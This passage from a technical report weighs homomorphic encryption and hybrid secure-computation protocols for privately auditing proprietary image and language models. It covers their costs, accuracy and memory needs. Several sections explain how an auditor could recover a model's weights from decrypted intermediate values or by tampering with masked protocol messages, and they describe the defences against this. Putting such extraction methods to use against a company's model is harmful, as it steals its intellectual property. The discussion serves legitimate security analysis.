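On CryptoNets, the client-aided version with ReLU processed 2,959 pictures per second over a local network. The version with $x^2$, which needed no help from the client, processed 1,998. Using the exact activation function was more faithful, and it was also faster because it allowed much smaller ciphertexts.

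### What the researchers measured

The researchers used MobileNetV2 with a width factor of 0.35, which gives most layers about a third of the standard number of channels. They tested it on pictures of five sizes, from 96×96 to 224×224 pixels. They ran the network with 56 threads on Intel Xeon servers with 376 gigabytes of memory each, connected by a local network that carried 9.4 gigabits per second. The encryption parameters gave 128-bit security. The table lists times for the local network and top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the network's first choice among 1,000 categories was right.

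| Picture size (pixels) | Accuracy, unencrypted | Accuracy, encrypted | Amortized time per picture | Time per batch | Traffic per picture | Client memory | Server memory |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 96 | 42.370% | 42.356% | 71 ms | 292 s | 38.4 MB | 8.6 GB | 60.3 GB |
| 128 | 50.032% | 49.982% | 116 ms | 475 s | 63.7 MB | 12.6 GB | 100.4 GB |
| 160 | 56.202% | 56.184% | 197 ms | 807 s | 107.5 MB | 17.9 GB | 161.0 GB |
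| 192 | 58.582% | 58.586% | 278 ms | 1,141 s | 152.2 MB | 24.2 GB | 239.2 GB |
| 224 | 60.384% | 60.394% | 381 ms | 1,559 s | 206.9 MB | 56.9 GB | 324.3 GB |

The network's 60% accuracy is modest for ImageNet because the network is so narrow, not because of encryption. Encryption lowered accuracy by 0.0136 percentage points on average, or about 7 pictures in 50,000. The largest change was at 128 pixels, where the encrypted network got 25 fewer pictures right. At 224 pixels, it got 5 more right. The client applied the exact activation functions, so the only errors came from CKKS's noise and rounding.

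These are net changes, so an auditor would still need to count label changes in both directions.

Much of the running time went into communication. When client and server ran on the same machine, the 224-pixel batch took 529 seconds instead of 1,559. The whole run transferred about 847 gigabytes, nearly all of it intermediate values sent to the client and back. The encrypted pictures made up about 30 gigabytes of that, as 150,528 ciphertexts of roughly 0.2 megabytes each.

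### An audit of 50,000 pictures

Suppose an auditor wanted to test this network on 50,000 pictures of 224×224 pixels, as many as there are in ImageNet's validation set. At 4,096 pictures per batch, that takes 13 batches:

$$13 \times 1{,}559\ \text{s} = 20{,}267\ \text{s} \approx 5.6\ \text{hours}.$$

The traffic would total 13 × 847 gigabytes, or about 11 terabytes. The last batch would contain only 848 pictures but require as much traffic and processing time as the others, because a ciphertext has the same size and takes the same time to process however many of its slots are filled.

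For the same reason, a single picture would take about as long as a full batch, roughly 26 minutes, and generate about 847 gigabytes of traffic. An auditor therefore couldn't use the figure of 381 milliseconds per picture to estimate the wait for one answer. An auditor who wanted to look at each answer before choosing the next picture could get through only about 55 pictures a day, so the method is much better suited to a fixed test set.

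The 2,000 mole photographs would fit into one batch of 2,048 slots, so complex packing wouldn't help. If the mole classifier were a network of this size, the audit would take 26 minutes.

These times assume a very fast local network. Transferring 11 terabytes would take about a day over an internet connection of one gigabit per second, and about ten days at 100 megabits per second. The auditor could avoid this delay by placing a computer in the company's building, but that computer would hold the secret key.

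The effect of encryption on the result would be small compared with the effect of chance. If accuracy is $p$ and there are $n$ pictures, the standard error from sampling is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.604 \times 0.396}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.0022,$$

or 0.22 percentage points. The average change from encryption was about a sixteenth of that. In a smaller audit, chance matters even more. For a miss rate of 10% among 300 cancers, the standard error is 1.7 points. An auditor who could afford either more precise encryption or more photographs should choose the photographs.

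### How the auditor could recover the weights

This setup would be fast and accurate enough for an audit, but it fails to keep the weights secret because the auditor sees the values that enter every activation function.

In the toy network, the auditor needs only three inputs, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), to recover the weights. The company sends back encrypted values from before ReLU, and the auditor decrypts them. For the first unit, they are 0, 1 and −3. The first value is the constant $b$, and because it is 0, the other two values are the weights. For the second unit, the values are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the weights are 0.5 and 1.

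The next layer is just as exposed, because the auditor knows its inputs (the ReLU outputs it computed) and decrypts its outputs. The same is true of every later layer.

The auditor doesn't need specially chosen inputs either. Each ordinary photograph gives one linear equation for a unit's weights, and a unit with $d$ inputs has $d + 1$ unknowns, including the constant. With at least that many sufficiently different photographs, the auditor can solve for them. If $X$ is a table with one row of layer inputs per photograph and a column of ones, and $y$ lists the unit's values, the least-squares solution is

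$$\hat{w} = (X^{\mathsf T}X)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}y.$$

Extra photographs average out the CKKS noise. In *CRISP*, Fang, Zheng and Gu (2026) tried this regression on the fully connected layer of a seven-layer image classifier and recovered the weights and constants with a mean squared error below 0.0001. They note that a regularized regression still gives an approximate solution if the inputs don't vary enough for an exact one.

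Convolutions are even easier to recover because they use the same few weights across the whole picture. A 3×3 filter on a colour picture has 27 weights and a constant. MobileNetV2's first layer applies each such filter at 12,544 positions in a 224-pixel picture, so one picture gives 12,544 equations for 28 unknowns. Its last layer has 1,280 inputs, so it needs at least 1,281 pictures, fewer than a third of a batch. Some of its layers follow one another with no activation function between them, so the auditor could recover only their combined effect, but that would be enough to run a copy. A single batch of ordinary test pictures would probably reveal the whole network.

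An auditor could do all this while following the protocol exactly. It could promise to delete the intermediate values, but the company couldn't check that it had, just as an auditor can't check a company's promise not to log test questions.

Boemer and colleagues acknowledged the leak and called their method a "placeholder for more secure implementations". *MP2ML* adds that such protocols may be unsuitable for deployment, especially when the model is intellectual property. An audit of a proprietary model is such a case. Client-aided inference could still be used for a model with public weights, but the auditor could download that model instead.

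### Masking the intermediate values

One solution is to keep homomorphic encryption for the linear layers and compute the activation functions with secure multi-party computation, in which neither side sees the values. Protocols that combine the two are called hybrid protocols. *MP2ML* works this way, and for the first unit of the toy network its steps look like this, with a modulus of 10,000 and a scale of 1,000:

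1. The company holds an encryption of −1, which is stored as 9,000 because negative numbers wrap around. It subtracts a random mask, 6,283, and sends the result to the auditor.
2. The auditor decrypts 2,717, which looks random.
3. The two computers jointly add the mask back and get 9,000. Numbers above 5,000 stand for negative values, so ReLU gives 0. They then add a second mask chosen by the company, 4,410. Neither side sees the 9,000 or the 0.
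4. The auditor receives 4,410, encrypts it and sends it to the company, which subtracts 4,410 under encryption. The company now holds a fresh encryption of 0.

The third step can use a garbled circuit. One party writes the calculation as a circuit of logic gates and replaces the 0 and 1 on every wire with random labels. It then encrypts each gate's table so that one label for each input unlocks only one output label. The other party gets the labels for its own input through oblivious transfer, a procedure that hides from the first party which labels were taken. The other party can then work through the circuit without learning what the intermediate labels stand for.

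The auditor still learns the number and type of activation functions, but not their inputs. ReLU stays exact, so the conversion preserves the model.

The masks add a lot of computation and network traffic to the activation functions. In *MP2ML*, 1,000 ReLUs took 161 milliseconds to prepare and 57 milliseconds during the run, with 24.3 megabytes of traffic. CryptoNets with ReLU processed 33.3 pictures per second, compared with 2,959 for the unprotected version. Larger encryption parameters account for part of that gap.

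### When the auditor breaks the protocol

Masking protects against an auditor who only reads the messages it receives, but not against one who changes the messages it sends. In the example, the auditor could enter 2,817 instead of 2,717 in the third step. The joint computation would then apply ReLU to a number 100 too large, and the company could not detect this.

*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) turned this into an attack that recovers a model's weights with between 22 and 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only the model's ordinary inputs and outputs. *MUSE*, the slides for the same work (Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2021), explains the central trick. The client adds a large number to a value before ReLU, so that the value is certainly positive and ReLU leaves it unchanged, and subtracts the same number afterwards. This removes ReLU from the network,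 leaving a system of linear equations.

The toy network's last layer shows how a client can use such shifts. With the input (2, 1), the units' outputs after ReLU are 0 and 2 and the logits are 1 and 3. If the auditor secretly adds 1 to the first output, the logits become 2 and 5. The increases, 1 and 2, are the last layer's two weights for that unit. Once the auditor knows the last layer, it can cancel the preceding ReLUs and solve for the layer before them.

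Each query here reveals as many weights as there are logits. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) describes an attack that works even if the client receives only the final label. The attack looks for inputs on the boundary between two labels, then shifts one hidden value at a time to find the point at which the shift starts to change the label. On the image classifier ResNet-18, it needed just under 50 queries per weight, with an average error below 0.03%.

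These rates suggest that a query limit could protect a masked model fairly well. Suppose the mole classifier has a million weights and two logits. The attack in *Muse* would need about 500,000 queries, so 2,000 photographs would reveal at most about 4,000 weights. If the auditor received only labels, the same 2,000 photographs would reveal about 40 weights at the rate for ResNet-18. The company would have to count slots rather than ciphertexts because one ciphertext can carry thousands of queries. Without masking, a query limit offers little protection because every photograph exposes thousands of intermediate values.

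A stronger defence makes cheating detectable. The company picks a secret number $\mu$, and for every hidden value $x$ the parties also carry along $\mu x$, split between them so that neither can read it. An auditor that shifts $x$ by 100 must also shift $\mu x$ by $100\mu$ to avoid detection, but it doesn't know $\mu$. If the two values no longer match, the company stops before releasing the result.

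*Muse* uses such checks. Its online phase, which has to wait for the client's input, was 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than in the equivalent protocol without protection. Most of the extra work happens earlier, in preparation. *SIMC 2.0* (2022) reports that *Muse* needs at least 15 times the total resources of Delphi, the protocol it builds on. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reduced the overhead of the protection. According to Fang and colleagues, it is at least four times as fast as *Muse* and needs less than a twenty-eighth of the communication.

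*CRISP* reduces the overhead further, partly by using the otherwise empty imaginary part of each slot, as complex packing does. It stores $x$ in the real part and $\mu x$ in the imaginary part, so one multiplication by a weight updates both. It also replaces garbled circuits with function secret sharing, in which each party holds a key that turns a masked input into its share of the answer. For a seven-layer classifier of small colour pictures, this lowered the online traffic for the activation functions from 2,109 megabytes to 1.36. A trusted third party or another secure protocol must supply the keys beforehand.

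All of these defences assume a dishonest client and an honest server. Srinivasan and colleagues justify this by noting that a prediction service has one server and many clients, who can easily stay anonymous. That reasoning fits an audit poorly, because the client is the auditor, a known organization that has signed a contract. These protocols protect the company's weights from the auditor but do not stop the company from running a different model.

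### What hybrid protocols cost now

*SecONNds* (Balla, 2025) reports some of the fastest times for hybrid inference on ImageNet. The system uses BFV, an exact homomorphic scheme, for the linear layers and assumes that both sides follow the protocol. The table compares it with nGraph-HE2 and *CRISP*. The last column assumes that the auditor runs 2,000 photographs one after another, except with nGraph-HE2, which runs them as one batch.

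| System and network | Are intermediate values hidden? | Does it catch a cheating client? | Preparation per picture | Online time per picture | Traffic per picture | 2,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| nGraph-HE2, narrow MobileNetV2 | No | No | None | 0.38 s amortized | 207 MB | 26 minutes |
| *SecONNds*, SqueezeNet | Yes | No | 8.3 s | 3.6 s | 458 MB | 6.6 hours |
| *SecONNds*, ResNet-50 | Yes | No | Not given | 25 s | 2,161 MB | 14 hours, without preparation |
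| *CRISP*, seven layers, small pictures | Yes | Yes | 16.4 s | 22.4 s | 214 MB | 22 hours |

The machines and networks differ, so only large gaps mean much. The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, because both networks are small and have similar top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures whose correct category is among the network's first five choices (82.8% for MobileNetV2 and 79.6% for SqueezeNet). Hiding the intermediate values made processing each picture take about thirty times as long and roughly doubled the traffic. *CRISP* ran on a laptop processor, but its network was far smaller than the others.

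Processing 2,000 photographs would still take a day or less in every row of the table, which is fast enough for an audit. With 50,000 photographs, SqueezeNet would take about a week and ResNet-50 about two weeks, and the ResNet-50 run would transfer about 108 terabytes.

These times would be longer if the parties were far apart. The fastest version of *SecONNds* needs 4,630 rounds of messages to process one picture with SqueezeNet. If each round took 50 milliseconds over the internet, the delay would add almost four minutes per picture. Another version needs only 1,084 rounds but more computation, and the parties could also process many pictures in the same rounds.

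Accuracy is less of a concern. *CRISP* lowered the accuracy of its test network from 81.61% to 81.56%. The standard version of *SecONNds* changes the logits by 0.0015% on average. A slower version, which took 11.1 seconds online per SqueezeNet picture, returns exactly the same logits as the unencrypted network once the company has converted the weights to 37-bit fixed-point numbers. An auditor would probably prefer the exact version, because any difference from the fixed-point model would be a sign that something had gone wrong.

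Boemer and colleagues' other proposed repair is to move the client's part of the work into a secure enclave. The enclave would first prove to the auditor which program it was running. It would then use the auditor's key to decrypt the values, apply the activation function and encrypt the results, so neither the auditor nor the company would see the values. This avoids garbled circuits, and if the enclave were next to the company's servers, the intermediate values would not have to cross the internet. But the security of the auditor's key would then depend on the hardware, and Balla notes that enclaves are vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. If the enclave were trusted with the key and every intermediate value, it could also run the linear layers, and homomorphic encryption would not be needed.

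## What fully encrypted inference costs now

In fully encrypted inference, the auditor sends an encrypted photograph and gets back encrypted logits, and nobody decrypts anything in between. The auditor never sees the intermediate values that would reveal the weights, and the two sides don't have to exchange messages while the network runs. But the company has to compute every activation function as a polynomial and restore the ciphertexts' levels by bootstrapping. In the MobileNetV2 experiment, the client used its key to compute the activations and restore the levels with little computation.

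Published running times for encrypted inference give either the latency, which is how long one input takes from start to finish, or the amortized time, which is the total running time divided by the number of inputs. *PRICE* (Nguyen, Manh and colleagues, 2026) lists figures for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, that show how much the two can differ. One earlier system took 2,271 seconds to classify a single picture on one processor thread. When it classified 50 pictures on 50 threads, the amortized time was 79 seconds per picture, because it used more of the processor and not because the method was faster. That run lasted 50 × 79 = 3,950 seconds, so an auditor would have waited longer for any one answer.

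With a newer way of packing the data, inference averaged 15.76 seconds per image in a batch of 512. The whole batch took about two and a quarter hours and needed around 370 gigabytes of memory. An auditor with a fixed set of 2,000 images would mostly care about the total time, which is about 9 hours for four batches.

### Small models

Small, shallow networks are the easiest case. Kun's credit card fraud detector has only about 19,000 weights, its input fits in one ciphertext, and it doesn't need bootstrapping. Kun reports that scoring an encrypted transaction takes 2 seconds on one processor thread, compared with 0.5 milliseconds for an unencrypted one, so encryption makes it about 4,000 times slower. Encrypting the input takes 19 milliseconds and decrypting the logits takes 0.5 milliseconds, so the company does nearly all of the work.

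The other HEIR demonstrations are larger. On one thread, a detector of unusual network traffic takes 30 seconds per input, a recommendation model takes 5 minutes, and a ten-layer convolutional network that detects a spoken trigger word takes 20 minutes. They need 60 to 90 gibibytes of memory, and the largest need about 40 gibibytes of evaluation keys. Running the trigger-word network on 2,000 inputs would take about 28 days on one thread.

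Kun's colleagues ran the encrypted recommendation model in about 500 milliseconds on a single graphics processor (GPU), 600 times faster than on one thread. That is about 50 times slower than the unencrypted model, which takes 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The unencrypted model would probably also run faster on a GPU, which would widen the gap. The recommendation model had also been adapted for homomorphic encryption rather than converted unchanged.

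Kun expects storing evaluation keys to become a bottleneck for services with many users, since each user needs a separate set. This is much less of a problem in an audit, because the auditor is the only key holder and sending 40 gibibytes takes about six minutes at one gigabit per second.

Uploading the encrypted inputs can be a bigger burden. A July 2026 demonstration at the Internet Engineering Task Force, described in IETF's *Hackathon*, classified a 32×32-pixel picture as "cat" or "not cat". Running the network took 77.8 seconds on nine threads, and the whole exchange took 90.1 seconds. The evaluation keys were 1.8 gigabytes, but an auditor would upload them only once. The encrypted picture was 192 megabytes, about 60,000 times the size of the original pixels. With this layout, an auditor would have to upload 384 gigabytes to test 2,000 such pictures.

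### Image classifiers

Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NPUFHE*, ran the same ResNet-20 that had taken 2,271 seconds on one thread. They used a Huawei Ascend neural processing unit (NPU), a chip built for ordinary AI work. Each encrypted CIFAR-10 picture took 9.87 seconds, compared with 810.70 seconds on a processor. Accuracy was 92.21% with encryption and 92.41% without it.

At these speeds, 2,000 pictures would take 5.5 hours on the NPU and almost 19 days on the processor. Because 9.87 seconds is a latency, the auditor could look at each answer before choosing the next picture and still test more than 8,000 pictures a day. But CIFAR-10 pictures have only 32×32 pixels, which would be too few for most photographs of moles.

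ImageNet pictures are closer to what the mole audit needs. *NeuJeans* (2023) ran the following networks on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. The times are latencies for a single picture, and the accuracies come from 3,000 pictures.

| Network | Activation function | Time | Accuracy, unencrypted | Accuracy, encrypted |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | $x^2$, after retraining | 5.35 s | 66.4% | 66.4% |
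| ResNet-18 | Close approximation of ReLU | 14.11 s | 67.2% | 64.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | Close approximation of ReLU | 40.76 s | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | Close approximation of ReLU | 56.08 s | 76.4% | 74.1% |

The first two rows show what happens when an auditor insists on something close to the original ReLU. ResNet-18 took 2.6 times as long as the version retrained with $x^2$, and the approximation lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points. The conversion still did not fully preserve the model, because *NeuJeans* replaced max-pooling with average pooling and trained the networks for another 20 rounds to adapt them to the change. MobileNetV2 has no max-pooling, so it probably did not need this step.

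For an audit, the loss of accuracy is more worrying than the running time. A drop of 2.3 points means at least 46 of 2,000 pictures get a different label. The accuracy of Boemer and colleagues' encrypted MobileNetV2, which used exact activation functions, changed by about a hundredth of a point. More accurate polynomials would reduce the loss, but they use more levels and so need more bootstrapping.

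In *NeuJeans*, bootstrapping and activation functions accounted for nearly all of the time needed to run MobileNetV2. The activation functions took 21.1 seconds and the main steps of bootstrapping took 18.4. The convolutions took only 0.4 seconds, partly because *NeuJeans* merges them with part of the bootstrapping. But in the four breakdowns that Peng and colleagues compared, multiplying by the weights took more than half of the total time. An auditor therefore can't assume that the same improvement will speed up every system.

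MobileNetV2 also allows a rough comparison with client-aided inference, an older method that takes 26 minutes for a batch of one picture or a few thousand. Full encryption is much faster for a single picture but much slower for 2,000. Those take about 23 hours, which is still a reasonable wait for an audit.

An ordinary processor is far slower at this scale. *Orion* (2023), a framework that converts PyTorch models, took 3.98 hours to run ResNet-34 on one picture and 8.98 hours to run ResNet-50, using one thread. It replaced ReLU with SiLU, a similar but smooth function, and max-pooling with average pooling, then trained both networks a little further. The encrypted output matched the unencrypted output to 8 bits, or about one part in 256, but this result comes from only one picture per network.

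*Orion* nevertheless used much less processor time than an earlier system, which took 2.53 hours on 32 threads to run a similar ResNet-50. That is 81 hours of processor time, compared with 9 for *Orion*. The earlier system bootstrapped 8,480 times and *Orion* 351 times. Even at *Orion*'s speed, 2,000 photographs would take one thread two years. Sixty-four threads could process them in 12 days if each had enough memory to work on a separate photograph.

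Batching can reduce the processor's work further. *FEnc$^2$* (2026) arranges the pixels so that convolutions need fewer rotations. With a batch of 16, its MobileNet took an amortized 328 seconds per picture on a processor, compared with 3,094 seconds for *Orion* on the same machine. However, the networks in *FEnc$^2$* use quadratic activation functions, so an auditor couldn't use them to test a trained ReLU network.

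Such speedups depend heavily on the baseline. On a GPU, *FEnc$^2$* reduced the time for ResNet-18 to 240 seconds per picture and beat every system it was compared with. Yet *NeuJeans* had run a ResNet-18 with a similarly simple activation function in 5.35 seconds, 45 times faster, on a different GPU and with different software. Bootstrapping added 191 seconds in *FEnc$^2$*, so the software for that step probably explains much of the difference. The auditor should ask for the running time of the network being audited on the machine that will run it, because a factor such as "nine times faster" is of little use for planning.

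Changing the weights can also save time. Peng and colleagues built *FIONA*, which retrains a network so that many groups of weights become −1, 0 or 1, up to a common scaling factor, and additions and subtractions can replace multiplications. This made the image classifier VGG11 run 2.38 times faster and two other networks 1.68 and 1.84 times faster, with an accuracy loss of less than one percentage point. However, an auditor would be testing the retrained weights instead of the original model's.

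### Encrypting only the last layer

*PRICE* avoids most of this overhead by running only the last linear layer on encrypted data. A trusted computer, such as a hospital's gateway, runs the earlier layers on unencrypted pictures, turning each picture into a short list of numbers called an embedding. It encrypts the embedding and sends it to an outside cloud, which runs the last layer and returns encrypted scores.

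A single linear layer is the easy case for CKKS because it needs no polynomial activation function and no bootstrapping. For such a layer, Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy was the same with and without encryption on five datasets, and that the largest relative error in a logit was about 0.03%.

In an audit, someone has to run the earlier layers on unencrypted photographs. If the auditor runs them, the company has to hand over most of its weights, and if the company runs them, it sees the photographs. *PRICE* works because its trusted computer is allowed access to both the weights and the photographs, but no party to the mole audit is allowed access to both.

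The encrypted layer's weights wouldn't stay secret for long either. An auditor who knows the embeddings and decrypts the logits could solve for the weights, just as in client-aided inference.

### Language models

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or word fragments. Models in the BERT family can label a text in one pass through the network. Llama models also generate text, which takes a further pass for each token they produce.

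In *SoK*, Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20 CKKS systems for language models of up to 8 billion weights. They classed only 20% of the implementations as model-preserving, which by their definition also requires keeping the entire prompt encrypted. They put encrypted inference at about four orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference. At that rate, a test that takes an hour on the unencrypted model would take more than a year on the same hardware.

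They conclude that CKKS can now handle the size and non-linear functions of these models but is still impractical for many applications in which people wait for an answer. An audit can allow more time. Kun recalls a practitioner who saw no problem with a computation taking a week if the client needs a report only once a month.

Al Badawi and colleagues also built POLARIS, an open-source reference system for GPUs that preserves the model. It currently supports encrypted inference for BERT-Tiny and BERT-Mini, which have about 4 million and 11 million weights. They found that accuracy on practical tasks stays high under the approximations CKKS needs, for models from BERT-Tiny up to Llama 3 8B. Since POLARIS can't yet run Llama encrypted, the Llama result presumably comes from testing the approximations without encryption, which covers the larger source of error but not the whole system.

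Open Source For You's *DESILO THOR Framework Runs Open Source LLM Fully Under Homomorphic Encryption* describes THOR as running open-source models without retraining, at close to practical speed, on about 128 tokens, or two sentences. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that THOR takes 602 seconds to process 128 tokens with BERT-Base, which has about 110 million weights, on one A100. Ten minutes for two sentences could be practical for an audit, but hardly for a chat service.

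Newer systems are much faster. Jayashankar and colleagues report that *Cerium*, which spreads the work over several GPUs, runs BERT-Base in 8.8 seconds. For Llama 3 8B, it takes 43 seconds to process a prompt and produce the first token. An earlier version took 295 seconds for 128 tokens on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs, or 134 seconds on eight of the newer B200s.

Fan and colleagues did the same kind of pass over 128 tokens in 366.4 seconds on a single H100, or about 2.9 seconds per token. A layout modelled on THOR's took 1,651.9 seconds with the same model, input and hardware. MOAI, an earlier system, took 224.53 seconds for only 8 tokens on one A100, or about 28 seconds per token. These figures are for reading a prompt, when the computer processes many tokens in parallel, and don't show how long it takes to write an answer.

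Memory was long as serious an obstacle as speed. Jayashankar and colleagues put the memory requirement for Llama 3 8B at 112 terabytes, although its weights take up only 16 gigabytes in 16-bit form. Before multiplying a ciphertext by some weights, the computer must turn the weights into a polynomial with thousands of coefficients and store each coefficient once for every prime in the modulus. The same weight often fills many slots. The intermediate ciphertexts and evaluation keys add to the total.

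*Cerium* shrinks the total more than a hundredfold by exploiting the repetition. If a vector repeats the same few numbers, most coefficients of its polynomial are zero, and the computer doesn't have to store them. Fan and colleagues also keep only part of the encoded model in memory at a time and prepare the rest as needed. Their run used at most 58.9 gibibytes, so it fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU.

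Kun puts the size of the evaluation keys for the largest encrypted language models at hundreds of gibibytes, well above the range Jayashankar and colleagues give for typical workloads. One auditor could still manage keys of that size, but they wouldn't fit in a single GPU's memory, and moving them in and out would slow the run.

### A budget by model size

The table below lists the main measurements in rough order of model size. Dashes mark missing figures. The last column assumes that the machine processes 2,000 inputs one after another and that language models need only a single pass per input.

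| Model and source | Retrained? | Hardware | Time per input | Memory and keys | Encrypted result compared with plain model | 2,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| Fraud detector, Kun | No | One processor thread | 2 s | One ciphertext per input | About 2 bits less precise | 67 minutes |
| Trigger-word detector, Kun | – | One processor thread | 20 min | 60–90 GiB; keys up to 40 GiB | – | 28 days |
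| ResNet-20, Ke and colleagues | – | One NPU | 9.87 s | 32 GiB on the chip; 21 GiB of keys before compression | 92.21% against 92.41% | 5.5 hours |
| MobileNetV2, *NeuJeans* | Probably unnecessary | One A100 | 40.76 s | – | – | 23 hours |
| ResNet-50, *NeuJeans* | Yes, for pooling | One A100 | 56.08 s | – | 74.1% against 76.4% | 31 hours |
| ResNet-50, *Orion* | Yes, for SiLU and pooling | One processor thread | 8.98 h | – | Agreed to 8 bits on one picture | 2 years |
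| BERT-Base, Jayashankar and colleagues | – | Several GPUs | 8.8 s | 1.5 TB before compression | – | 4.9 hours |
| Llama 3 8B, Fan and colleagues | No | One H100 | 366.4 s | 58.9 GiB | Perplexity 12.79 against 12.67, before encryption | 8.5 days |
| Llama 3 8B, Jayashankar and colleagues | – | Several GPUs | 43 s | 112 TB before compression | – | 24 hours |

If the company has suitable GPUs, time is no longer the main reason to rule out a fixed test of a model in this range. The accuracy column has gaps, and its figures are mostly averages or come from very few encrypted runs, so the auditor would still have to compare the two versions of the company's own model.

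None of these models has more than 8 billion weights. If running time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model a hundred times as large as Llama 3 8B would take about 70 minutes per pass on the hardware that *Cerium* used, and 2,000 passes would take more than three months. Such a model would also need far more memory, so these times are probably underestimates.

### Writing an answer one token at a time

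An encrypted language model can't easily write an answer on its own. After reading the prompt, it produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary software picks one of the most likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Under encryption, the company can't see which logit is largest, so the auditor has to take part:

1. The auditor encrypts the prompt, and the company runs the model on it.
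2. The company returns the encrypted logits for the next token.
3. The auditor decrypts them, chooses a token, encrypts it and sends it back.
4. The company runs the model on the new token, reusing encrypted values that it stored from the earlier text, and returns the next set of logits.

This repeats until the answer is finished. Kun knows of no system that avoids the round trip.

Letting the auditor pick each token is simpler and exact, but in principle the company could pick it under encryption. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so finding the largest logit would take 15 successive rounds of comparisons. With the accurate sign approximation of Lee and colleagues, each round would use about 14 levels, or about 210 in total, so the company would have to bootstrap many times for every token. If two logits were nearly equal, the result could also be a blend of two tokens.

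In Fan and colleagues' system, the client converts each token into the list of numbers that the first layer expects, using a table that is part of the model, so this part is leaked to the client. For Llama 2 7B, the table has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, or 131 million weights, about 2% of the model. Llama's weights are public, and Fan and colleagues don't try to protect them. A company with a secret model could keep the table and have the auditor send an encrypted vector with a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the table gives the right row but takes some extra computation.

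Park and colleagues measured how long it takes to generate text. They ran Llama 2 7B without retraining it, but added a fixed prefix before the input. The prompt could have up to 4,096 tokens, of which only the last 128 were encrypted. In January 2026, on eight RTX 4090 gaming GPUs, reading the prompt took 85 seconds and each output token took 33 seconds. In later slides for the same work, they report 15 seconds to the first token and 1 second for each further token on eight newer RTX 5090s. One generation of hardware couldn't account for a thirty-fold drop in the time per output token, so most of the improvement probably came from software.

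Suppose an auditor has 1,000 prompts and wants an answer of 200 tokens to each. The first token comes with the reading of the prompt, which leaves 199. At the January speed, the run takes

$$1{,}000 \times (85 + 199 \times 33)\ \text{s} = 6{,}652{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 77\ \text{days}.$$

At the later speed, it takes

$$1{,}000 \times (15 + 199 \times 1)\ \text{s} = 214{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 2.5\ \text{days}.$$

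If the auditor rewrites the test as multiple-choice questions, the model needs to generate only one token per answer. The same 1,000 prompts then take 15,000 seconds, or 4.2 hours, about a fourteenth of the time needed for written answers. For comparison, 1,000 pictures would take 11 hours with the fully encrypted MobileNetV2 and 2.7 hours with ResNet-20 on the NPU.

Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. At one second per token, 5,000 tokens per prompt would bring the run to 58 days. The prompts don't depend on each other, so ten sets of eight GPUs could finish in about six days, but that would mean paying for 80 GPUs. The auditor's computer would also have to stay online with the secret key throughout the run to answer almost five million messages.

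Encrypting only the end of the prompt could suit some audits. If the test puts a short secret question after long public instructions, the company can process the instructions unencrypted. The secret part must then fit into 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, which is too short for a confidential medical record or a long piece of code. Al Badawi and colleagues wouldn't count this arrangement as model-preserving, because part of the prompt is readable.

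### Measured and projected gains from hardware

All of the large gains so far come from GPUs and AI chips that companies can already buy. These chips are good at doing the same simple operation on many numbers at once, which suits CKKS, but they were designed for much smaller numbers. Ke and colleagues' NPU multiplies 8-bit integers, but their ciphertexts consist of 28-bit numbers, so they split each number into four 7-bit digits, multiply matrices of digits and combine the results.

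Memory limits the NPU as well. The rotation keys took up 21 of the chip's 32 gibibytes. To speed up multiplication, the software stored a second, precomputed number with every number in the keys. Ke and colleagues halved the space by keeping only the precomputed number and computing the original whenever the chip needed it.

Bootstrapping has become much faster. The 2018 procedure took about a second per slot. *Cerium* bootstraps a ciphertext in 7.5 milliseconds on several GPUs. In *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (2026), one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, refreshed a ciphertext with 16,384 complex slots in 6.10 milliseconds, or 0.37 microseconds per slot. This method can also apply a smooth activation function such as GELU during the refresh.

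However, the fast version has a precision of only 7.4 bits. That means an error of about 0.006 if a network's values range up to 1, and about 0.3 if they range up to 50. Lee and colleagues ruined ResNet-20 with an activation function that was off by at most 0.049 on the range up to 50. Other networks may tolerate larger errors, but an auditor couldn't assume that running *Orion*'s 351 bootstrapping operations at 6.10 milliseconds each would give a usable ResNet-50 in about two seconds.

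Custom chips for homomorphic encryption are less certain. The published running times for designs such as CraterLake, ARK and Cinnamon come from simulations. Jayashankar and colleagues consider these designs currently impractical to produce widely because they are expensive to make and require the most advanced manufacturing. Kun plans for HEIR to support hardware from Niobium, Cornami and Optalysys, but expects GPUs and similar chips to handle the computation until custom chips are available in quantity.

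The possible gain from custom chips may also be smaller than it once seemed. On small workloads, *Cerium* on GPUs matched the simulated times for CraterLake and came within a factor of 2.3 of ARK and 4.4 of Cinnamon, which uses several chips. A 4.4-fold speedup would shorten the run of 1,000 written answers from 59 hours to 13, which is modest compared with a gap of four orders of magnitude.

Some published times for large models are projections too, even though they involve real GPUs. Jayashankar and colleagues point out that earlier studies timed each component separately and added up the results, which leaves out the time spent moving terabytes of data between components. An auditor should therefore ask the company for one complete encrypted run of the converted model, and for its running time, memory use and key size, before agreeing to a schedule.

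## Checking that the right model was run

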